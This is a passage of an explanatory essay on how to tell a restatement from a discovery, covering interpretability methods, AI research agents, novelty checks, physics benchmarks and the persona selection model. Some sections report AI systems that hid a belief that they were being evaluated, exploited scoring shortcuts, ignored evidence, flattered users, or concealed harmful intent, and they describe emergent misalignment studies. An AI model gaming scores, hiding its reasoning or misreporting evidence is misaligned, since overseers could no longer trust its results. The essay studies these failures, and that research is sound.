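Ayonrinde and others proposed MDL-SAEs, which choose a sparse autoencoder by description length. The usual measure is the number of active features, which a larger dictionary can reduce. A dictionary with a separate feature for every activation needs only one active feature at a time, but it is just a codebook. Description length also includes the bits needed to specify which features are active, and these increase with dictionary size. Specifying which 32 of 262,144 features are active takes about 458 bits. Doubling the dictionary while keeping 32 features active raises this to about 490 bits.

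According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and stopped autoencoders from splitting features unnecessarily. But the shortest description of the activations can include a lot that the network never uses, so the method didn't ensure that the features affect what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still considered ensuring this an open problem in 2025.

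Compact proofs, introduced by Jason Gross and colleagues, address that problem by tying the explanation to the network's performance. Suppose a small network must name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. A researcher who thinks the network gives the most weight to the largest number could instead check this for the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers and assume the worst about everything else. This proves a minimum accuracy, which will be low if the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much.

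Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. This is the most demanding of the three proposals because a wrong explanation can't score well just because it is plausible. But a proof must allow for every small interaction the explanation leaves out, and large models have vast numbers of them. In 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described scaling the method to such models as an open problem.

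The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, proposed surprise accounting, which does not require a strict proof. It adds the surprise in the explanation (the facts about the network that one must accept without a reason) to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given the explanation. Suppose a network gives the right yes-or-no answer to all 64 possible inputs. To someone who expects random answers, this is 64 bits of surprise. If an explanation requires accepting 20 bits of facts about the weights and then makes each correct answer 90% likely, about 10 bits remain and the total is about 30. An explanation that lists the 64 answers contains 64 bits of surprise itself, so the total does not fall.

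This is a two-part code applied to a network's behaviour, with the weights available for deriving predictions. It requires calculating how likely an answer is given an incomplete argument, and the center had no general method for doing that. By 2025 the center was concentrating on a more direct test of whether someone who studies a network's weights can estimate its average output more accurately than someone who uses the same amount of computing power to run it on random inputs.

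### How far complete accounts have got

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully by breaking the models into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less and inspecting their activations directly is more urgent. Another is that the company needs to investigate specific incidents in which its models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*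 (2025) describes.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both copies score higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

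A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that the description is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a sentence about the weather stands for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it. They also checked their findings about Claude with other methods, such as changing the prompt. Those checks are better evidence than the reconstruction score, because the model could have responded in a way that contradicted the description.

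## Can AI research systems tell a restatement from a discovery?

AI systems now make real discoveries. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow, can break down (Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through long tasks with little supervision. The agents constructed a case in which a smooth force drives the fluid and some quantity in the solution becomes infinite within a finite time. The proof took them 88 hours, and a computer then checked every step.

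Agents can also produce restatements of old results faster than people can read them. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether AI systems can tell a restatement from a discovery.

### What a proof checker certifies

OpenAI used Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from what came before. This shows that the theorem is correct, provided its formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but not that it is new, since Lean would also accept a proof copied from a textbook.

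A theorem follows from axioms people already accept, so it can only be new in the way the factors of 8,633 are new to someone who hasn't worked them out. Nobody had proved the Navier–Stokes result before, but mathematicians disagree about where its ideas came from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed an approach for irregular forces. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge extended it to smooth forces over about a year of work with AI agents. They proved similar breakdowns for two related systems of equations and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent.

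Gusev and Bernal Neira report that later in September, OpenAI said the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems, though the company had not yet published the results. OpenAI also announced an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on assessing and communicating such work.

Novelty is harder to establish when agents produce many smaller results. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that they would need months to review it all. They have found no major scientific error in what they have checked, but don't claim that all of it is new.

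### Recognising a paper in disguise

Most systems that generate research ideas include a novelty check, which compares each idea with earlier papers and rejects it if it is too similar. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these checks on restatements of 95 papers, all dated after March 2026 and so too recent for the judging models to have seen in training. They had a language model rewrite each paper as four research proposals. The easiest to recognize changed little more than the voice, while the hardest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point.

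Each check received a proposal and up to 20 earlier papers, including the one the proposal restated, so it should have rejected the proposal. The researchers then removed that paper. The same proposal was new relative to the remaining papers, so the check should have accepted it.

They also collected 400 ideas that a language model had generated from papers published in 2025. Another language model judged that each idea contained at least one contribution that appeared in later papers and none that appeared in earlier ones. A good check should accept these ideas too. The table includes the researchers' own check (ClaimNov) and one by Si and colleagues.

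| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Same proposals rejected without the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
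| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check by Si and colleagues caught every disguised restatement, but only because it rejected nearly everything. ScholarEval raised no false alarms because it rejected nothing. Liu and colleagues had to decide how to turn the output of ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist into a verdict, so those rows partly reflect their choices. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well on all three measures, and the difference between them may be due to chance.

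ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims and searches earlier papers for the closest matches. One language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and a stronger model uses these ratings to judge whether the proposal is new. The stronger model rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas when it had these ratings and 11.8% when it had only the abstracts of similar papers. A stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if earlier work covered any central claim, caught all 380 disguised restatements but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. Most good research repeats some established claims, so a check has to determine whether a proposal adds anything to them.

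ClaimNov is worse at identifying the earlier work. Liu and colleagues also tested ClaimNov on 160 papers for which a peer reviewer had said that a specific earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. It ranked that earlier paper first in only 21% of cases, while a simple text comparison did so in 37%.

These tests are easier than real research because the original was among the 20 or fewer papers the check had. In practice, the check would have to find the original among millions, perhaps in another field with a different vocabulary. An idea can also be absent from the literature and still restate the empirical content of a known one. If nobody had described the invented planet's orbit by a fixed sum of distances, the second astronomer's account would count as novel, although it predicts the same positions as the cosine formula. To catch this, a check would have to work out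 and compare what each account predicts.

### Language models as judges of novelty

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared language models with human experts. They had a language model reconstruct the research questions addressed in 746 recent computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work behind each paper and proposed five questions of their own. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions on originality, non-obviousness, and how well they addressed a gap in earlier research.

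For 50 of the papers, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of five from GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. They and the two models had to decide which question was less obvious:

| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
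| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, so the judgement is partly a matter of taste. The authors' questions came from highly cited papers, so the result doesn't show that people generally ask better questions than GPT-5.5. But the experts and the models judged the same pairs and leaned in opposite directions. A research system that used either model to select ideas would often have discarded the question the experts preferred.

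The experts complained that many generated questions sounded as if they filled a gap but were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. Text similarity didn't reveal this, since by that measure the authors' own questions were closer to the background papers than the models' were. Sinhahajari and colleagues could detect it by asking Gemini to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3 where lower is better. The authors' questions averaged 0.47 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55. However, this fault hardly affected Gemini's novelty scores.

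### What research agents produce

Agents that carry out a whole project can be judged on their results as well as their ideas. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as making a program faster or training a better model, and three attempts at each. They kept each model's best attempt at each task, 252 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these solutions into eight categories, and the researchers reviewed every solution it labelled a novel approach.

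They accepted only three solutions as novel. Another 111 combined established techniques, and 16 exploited shortcuts in the scoring. In one of the novel solutions, the model Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how parts of the picture were moving and then correcting the result. The techniques were familiar, but using them this way was not an obvious step from the standard approaches to the task.

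The tasks rewarded high scores, not originality, and many human engineers would also have combined known techniques. The researchers may also have missed novel solutions that Claude had put in another category. Even a solution that uses only known methods can establish something new. For example, a measurement could disprove the claim that a program now runs twice as fast, regardless of who invented the techniques. The 16 shortcuts are more worrying because they raised the score without achieving what it was supposed to measure.

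When agents write up their work, the paper may look sound even though its parts don't fit together. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-written papers with human ones on similar problems and compared them on six measures, including how often later sections repeat earlier ones and whether a paper with tables of results gives any concrete example. Combined, these measures identified the AI-written paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a detector that examines the wording. The number of sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to was a better indicator on its own, at 90.5%.

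All the human papers had been accepted at leading venues, so some of the difference may come from that selection. The measures also don't assess novelty, so a clear restatement could score higher than a badly written discovery. An author can also improve the score without improving the paper. When Oh and colleagues told a language model which faults to fix, it removed one repeated sentence along with four citations to earlier work. That made the paper less repetitive but made it harder for readers to see what was new.

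### Do agents use their evidence?

A discovery about the world depends on observations that could have turned out differently. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents handle such observations in eight scientific domains. In one task, an agent had to identify the metals in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and watching for changes. In another, it had to work out a hidden electrical circuit from resistance measurements.

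To measure the use of evidence, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the agents' written reasoning as proposing a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, drawing a conclusion, revising a belief or committing to a hypothesis. Claude also marked which steps drew on others, so the researchers could find results that an agent had obtained and then ignored. Its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 records.

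Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an analysis of 619 tasks performed by AI agents. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the tasks and made claims they never tested in 53%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. The 68% includes every task in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, and an agent might have used a result without writing that it did. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

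Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found a similar problem in newer models, using a method that doesn't rely on what agents write about their reasoning. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in cells and made altered versions of the data that either lacked the evidence for the correct answer or supported a different one. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that marks a certain type of cell. It noticed that this gene, PECAM1, was missing from the data and chose it anyway because it was the only option left.

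Three Claude models averaged 95% on the original data and 83% with no data. When the data were reversed to support a different answer, they gave that answer in only 61% of runs. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in evidence only if the agent got it right, followed the reversed data, and either changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was missing. Only 41% of answers qualified. An agent that gives the textbook answer whatever the data contain is restating known biology, even when the answer is correct, and would miss a real discovery that contradicted the textbook.

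A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The usual scoring methods would not have revealed the problem either. The official score and language-model judges both compared answers with the original key, so they usually scored an agent that ignored the reversed data higher than one that followed it.

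However, the agents could analyse the evidence when they couldn't rely on what they remembered. For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels. Without data, the agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With the data, they did almost as well as before, and they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%. Some benchmarks use invented laws of nature so that agents can't rely on memory there either.

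Another approach is to make agents record what they believe. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Without the procedure, the agent proposed and tested hypotheses but never explicitly updated a belief. When it used the procedure, the hypotheses it eventually supported had started with much the same probabilities as those it rejected, so its first guesses hadn't determined the verdicts. The agent still interpreted the evidence itself, perhaps wrongly, but a reader can see which result changed a probability and check that result.

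### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

Many people have come away from long conversations with a chatbot believing that they have made an important scientific breakthrough. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, warns that far more people have been fooled this way than have made real breakthroughs. The theories of people who have been fooled often combine ideas from several fields.

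Combining fields is an easy way to produce something that nobody has written before. If three fields each have 100 well-known ideas, there are a million ways to combine one from each, and hardly any will have appeared in print. A chatbot can truthfully report that it found no earlier version. Few readers know all three fields well enough to object, and people tend to like explanations that connect many facts. But the combination is a unification in Myrvold's sense only if it makes facts in one field informative about facts in another.

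The post proposes two main checks. The first is to show the idea to a recent model that was not part of the conversation, after deciding how to respond to its verdict. This removes the influence of months of encouragement, but the new model may have the same preferences as the judges that favored GPT-5.5's questions. Models also tend to flatter users, so a negative verdict is more informative than a positive one.

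The second check is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis in a sentence or two and find an experiment for which it predicts a different result from existing theories. The author should publish the prediction before running the experiment. The experiment provides much stronger evidence than a chatbot's opinion because its result can contradict the theory. Even a useful restatement, such as Lagrange's version of mechanics, would fail this check, but that is only a problem if its author presents it as a discovery about how things move.

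### Why alignment research is hard to check

Conceptual work on alignment, such as the arguments about utility functions and scheming, often has no formal proof for a reviewer to check and no measurement to repeat. Some researchers nevertheless hope that AI agents will do a growing share of alignment research as they become more capable. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could lead people to release a dangerous system even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

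Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Suppose an experiment shows that a training method makes a small model more honest. Someone has to judge what this implies about a much more capable model, because releasing that model to find out could do serious harm. In most sciences, later tests eventually expose errors of judgement. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, an error could be exposed by a model causing a catastrophe.

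Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and may keep making the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. More advanced agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

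Mistaking restatements for discoveries would be especially dangerous when judging whether an AI system is safe. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start at even, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. The odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, if the results are independent, but only to 2 to 1 if all ten papers repeat the same result in different words. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, so their papers may overlap in ways that are hard to see. Readers who treat those papers as independent could become far too confident that the system is safe, even if every paper is correct.

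Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about future systems and do not measure how often this happens. They think the problem may be solvable. Researchers could test agents on projects that people completed after the agents' training data ended, and compare the two sets of conclusions. They could also have non-experts judge work with AI help in areas where experts know the answer, to see which kinds of help lead to correct judgements. Or they could break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, although someone must still combine them without counting the same evidence twice.

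Their most relevant proposal is to compress the research itself. An agent would periodically replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones meant to contain what researchers had learned. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate those predictions were. People would have much less to read, and ten versions of one result might become a single paper. But if the original conclusions were wrong, predicting them would still produce a high score. The score measures how well the new papers restate the collection, so researchers would still have to test them against experiments that the collection doesn't include.

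## How can a researcher test which of the two they have?

A person or an AI assistant can use the five steps below to learn a good deal about a compact new account of a field before running any experiment. If an assistant helped develop the account, a copy without access to the earlier conversation should follow the steps instead.

### Five steps

1. Write down what the account forbids before looking at new data. Give numbers where possible, and mark the results that the older account allows. An author who leaves this until later can stretch the account to cover whatever turns up, as the quinarians did with their circles. The list can still mislead if it contains only results that nobody expects anyway.

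2. Replace each new term with its definition and see what still follows. If only familiar claims remain, the account is a restatement, like Feynman's *U* = 0. A vague definition can survive this step, because its author can read it differently in each case.

3. Apply the same method to shuffled or invented data. For example, reverse the outcomes of some experiments and ask a colleague who doesn't know which ones to explain them all in the account's terms. If the false results get equally good explanations, the explanations of the true ones are no evidence. Researchers who ran sparse autoencoders on random networks caught an error of this kind. The answer depends on which invented data they choose, as it did for the Titius–Bode rule.

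4. Ask whether measuring one thing now fixes the value of another, or at least narrows it down. Myrvold's measure expresses this in bits. An account that connects nothing may be only a list under one name. But a theorist can also assert a connection that holds by chance, and this step won't expose it.

5. Score the old and new accounts on later data in bits. Users of each account forecast the results in advance, and their penalty is the code length of the results, as under MDL. A better score doesn't show that the new account is true, since a third account might do better still.

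Suppose that in each of ten experiments, the user of the new account gives a certain result 80% and the user of the old one gives it 50%. Each success gains the new account log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits, and each failure costs it 1.32. With eight successes the total is

8 × 0.68 − 2 × 1.32 ≈ 2.8 bits,

so the odds shift towards the new account by a factor of about seven. If the two accounts are restatements of each other, the difference stays at zero however many experiments anyone runs.

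### Trying the steps on the persona selection model

Three researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a compact account of how AI assistants behave. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. To predict text well, the base model has to simulate the people and characters who might have written it or appear in it, and these are its personas. In a second stage, post-training, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". Under the persona selection model (PSM), post-training mainly selects and refines one of the existing personas. Every training example counts as evidence about who the Assistant is:

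new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × *P*(the trained answer | that persona).

To predict what an AI assistant will do, one then asks what that character would do.

Much of the evidence was known before the post appeared in February 2026. In 2025 researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect went away when the user's request in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century and said there were 38 US states. Marks and colleagues explain all three results by what each behavior suggests about a person. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, someone who does so on request is just following instructions, and someone who uses old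 bird names probably lives in the past.

The idea is older than these results. Marks and colleagues claim no originality and cite versions from 2022, so emergent misalignment could have tested the idea if someone had derived a forecast from it beforehand. A 2026 finding by Tice and others comes closer to a test. They reported that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text makes the finished assistant behave better. In the comments on a forum copy of *the persona selection model*, one of its authors says the post's first draft was complete before that paper came out.

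PSM does rule out some results. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions secret. They could train it to say that it can't reveal them, or to lie and say that it doesn't know them. Under PSM, training it to lie should make it more willing to lie about other things. If both kinds of training left it equally honest, that would be evidence against PSM.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona, that the model always stays in character, that it simulates the Assistant well, or that PSM explains all of its behaviour. Each exception is reasonable, but a researcher could use them together to explain away many failed predictions. For example, some assistants have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few educated people would make. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model's limited ability, much as a novelist's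 factual error might appear in a character's speech. A researcher could test that explanation by checking whether the base model makes the same mistake outside a conversation with the Assistant.

Replacing the new terms leaves a claim that does not mention personas. If people who do *a* in the pre-training text are also unusually likely to do *b*, training a model to do *a* should make it do *b* more often. This goes beyond the 2025 results because it covers pairs of behaviours that nobody has tried, but only if researchers measure the association in the text. If they infer the persona from the trained model's behaviour, the claim is only that the model behaves like a character who behaves that way.

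A commenter on the forum argued that PSM would have explained the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, the commenter reasoned, so if the model had stayed harmless, people could have said that it had selected a careless but decent persona. The author replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness, since about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that gives every user full access to a file. The author would not have treated a harmless model as strong evidence against PSM, but thought it would be absurd to treat it as evidence for it.

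That position is coherent. If PSM gave emergent misalignment a probability of 30% and a rival account gave it 1%, seeing the misalignment would multiply the odds on PSM by 30, while not seeing it would reduce them by only about 30%. But neither side pointed to probabilities recorded beforehand, so the verdict on insecure code is "cannot yet be told". PSM does better on the bird names. The commenter admitted that the opposite result would have been harder to explain, since it would require many people today to use archaic names for fun.

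A control experiment can show how much of a result depends on the proposed cause. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct and stable. They had four models answer a questionnaire in the roles of 100 characters. The consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, the control, so most of the drop did not depend on the harmful content. The insecure code also pushed answers towards the ends of the scale much more than the secure code did, which is better evidence for their proposal than the drop in consistency.

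PSM does connect some measurements. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a pattern of activations linked to a trait early in pre-training can still strengthen or weaken that trait in the finished assistant. Other connections fail. If harmful training selects a malicious character, a model that gives harmful answers should also describe itself as harmful. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained six versions of one model, each on a different kind of harmful data, and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice chose the aligned one every time, although they also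 gave many harmful answers. This doesn't refute PSM, because Marks and colleagues had allowed for an incoherent persona, but it does mean that a researcher can't predict from harmful answers alone how a model will describe itself.

The clearest later success comes from Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram told an assistant to harbour a secret desire to harm the user but to act helpfully, and filtered out every answer that looked suspicious. If post-training selects a persona that the base model already has, the base model should find traces of it. Amram therefore measured how probable the base model found each answer *x* after two different descriptions of the assistant:

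log *P*(*x* | "secretly wants to harm the user") − log *P*(*x* | a neutral description).

Amram added up this difference over 30 answers. A batch from the secretly harmful assistant scored higher than a batch from an ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram asked models which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time and the assistant's own model 36%. The method failed to distinguish secretly harmful assistants from secretly friendly ones by the number sequences they wrote.

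This counts against the view that post-training builds the Assistant from scratch. It is weaker evidence against the rival account that post-training changes the base model only slightly and personas play no special part, because the base model should recognise the traces under that account too. Amram also changed the paper's main example after correcting the competing method and finding that it did about as well on the original example. Amram discloses this, but a forecast written beforehand would have settled which example to use.

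Another later result is hard to score. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories in which helpful people start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people talk about crows. In later ordinary conversations, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of cases and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The paper suggests that this may conflict with PSM, since stories about other people are no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and a habit of mentioning bees hardly belongs to any existing persona. A defender could reply that the stories taught the model how helpful characters behave, and the Assistant is a helpful character. Because PSM's users can derive either prediction, that the habit transfers or that it doesn't, nobody can say how many bits PSM gained or lost. Until they state probabilities for future experiments,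 the verdict on the last step is also "cannot yet be told".

### Tests designed for machines

NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues presented in 2026, tests AI systems on altered laws of physics so that they can't pass by recalling a textbook. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics, and the agent must choose its own experiments to find the altered equation. In such a task, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. An agent that gave Newton's law from memory would be wrong, and could find this out from its own measurements.

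*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses two scores for these tasks. For the first, a language model judges whether the agent's formula is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants, so a restatement of the right law counts as correct. The second measures how far the formula's predictions are from the truth on 5,000 new inputs. An agent needs to do well on both, because the first score doesn't detect wrong constants, and a flexible formula of the wrong form can predict well over a limited range.

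LLM-SRBench, from 2025, disguises known equations instead. As *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, its designers pick one of an equation's inputs and solve for it. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, could become

*r* = √(*G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *F*).

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) includes 111 problems that disguise a known law by writing it in an unusual form. The disguised form has the same empirical content as the usual one, so a system that recognises the law and does the algebra can still pass without discovering anything. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones and are harder to recall. The best score was 31% when the benchmark appeared in April 2025, which is little guide to what current models can do.

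Agents that expect altered laws may also report changes that aren't there. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a simulated room with ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing, alongside 14 other scenes that each change one law. An agent that reports a strange law in the ordinary room has explained an effect that doesn't exist.

These benchmarks have a known answer. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system for when there is none. It proposes hypotheses about a data set, writes programs to test them, and concentrates on areas where the results change a language model's answers most. To measure the change, it asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. It turns the counts of yes and no into a distribution over *θ*, the probability that the data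 support the hypothesis. The Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions:

surprise = ∫ after(*θ*) log₂ [after(*θ*) / before(*θ*)] d*θ*.

Suppose two of the model's ten answers are yes before it is given the result, and all ten of its answers afterwards are yes. The system adds the second set of answers to the first, so its average estimate of *θ* rises from 25% to 59%, and the surprise is about 4.6 bits. The system counts a finding as surprising only if the average crosses 50%.

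The measure depends on the information the model already had, which may be less than specialists have. Some of the data sets come from published studies, so a finding can score as surprising years after publication. A restatement can also score as surprising. For example, a model might rate the cosine formula for the invented planet's orbit as likely and still rate the fixed sum of distances, which restates it, as unlikely.

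Searching for surprises also favours flukes. Agarwal and colleagues let the system test 500 hypotheses on each data set. If all 500 were false and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 25 would pass, and all of those would count as surprising if the model had rightly rated them unlikely. In their study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that the measure marked as surprising also surprised human experts. This is good evidence that the measure detects more than gaps in what the model has learned, but a fluke can surprise experts too.

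### What the procedure costs

Scoring in bits takes the most work. At the rate in the earlier example, reaching ten bits would take about 36 experiments, and each test of PSM may require training a model. Holding back data for a later test also leaves less for building the account. A historian who sets aside six of twelve revolutions may define the conditions badly because the remaining six are too few.

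An editor who required every account to pass every step of the procedure would wrongly reject useful restatements, such as Lagrange's mechanics or the later form of Balmer's formula. The editor might also wrongly reject new frameworks, which may not yet rule out any observations.

An author can avoid this by calling the account a restatement and saying what it makes easier, a claim that can also be tested. A teacher could give two groups of students the same unfamiliar problems about rods and joints, have one group use Newton's method and the other Lagrange's, and compare how many each group solves. Developers could test PSM in the same way by asking two groups of engineers, only one of which has read it, to predict the side effects of a planned round of training.
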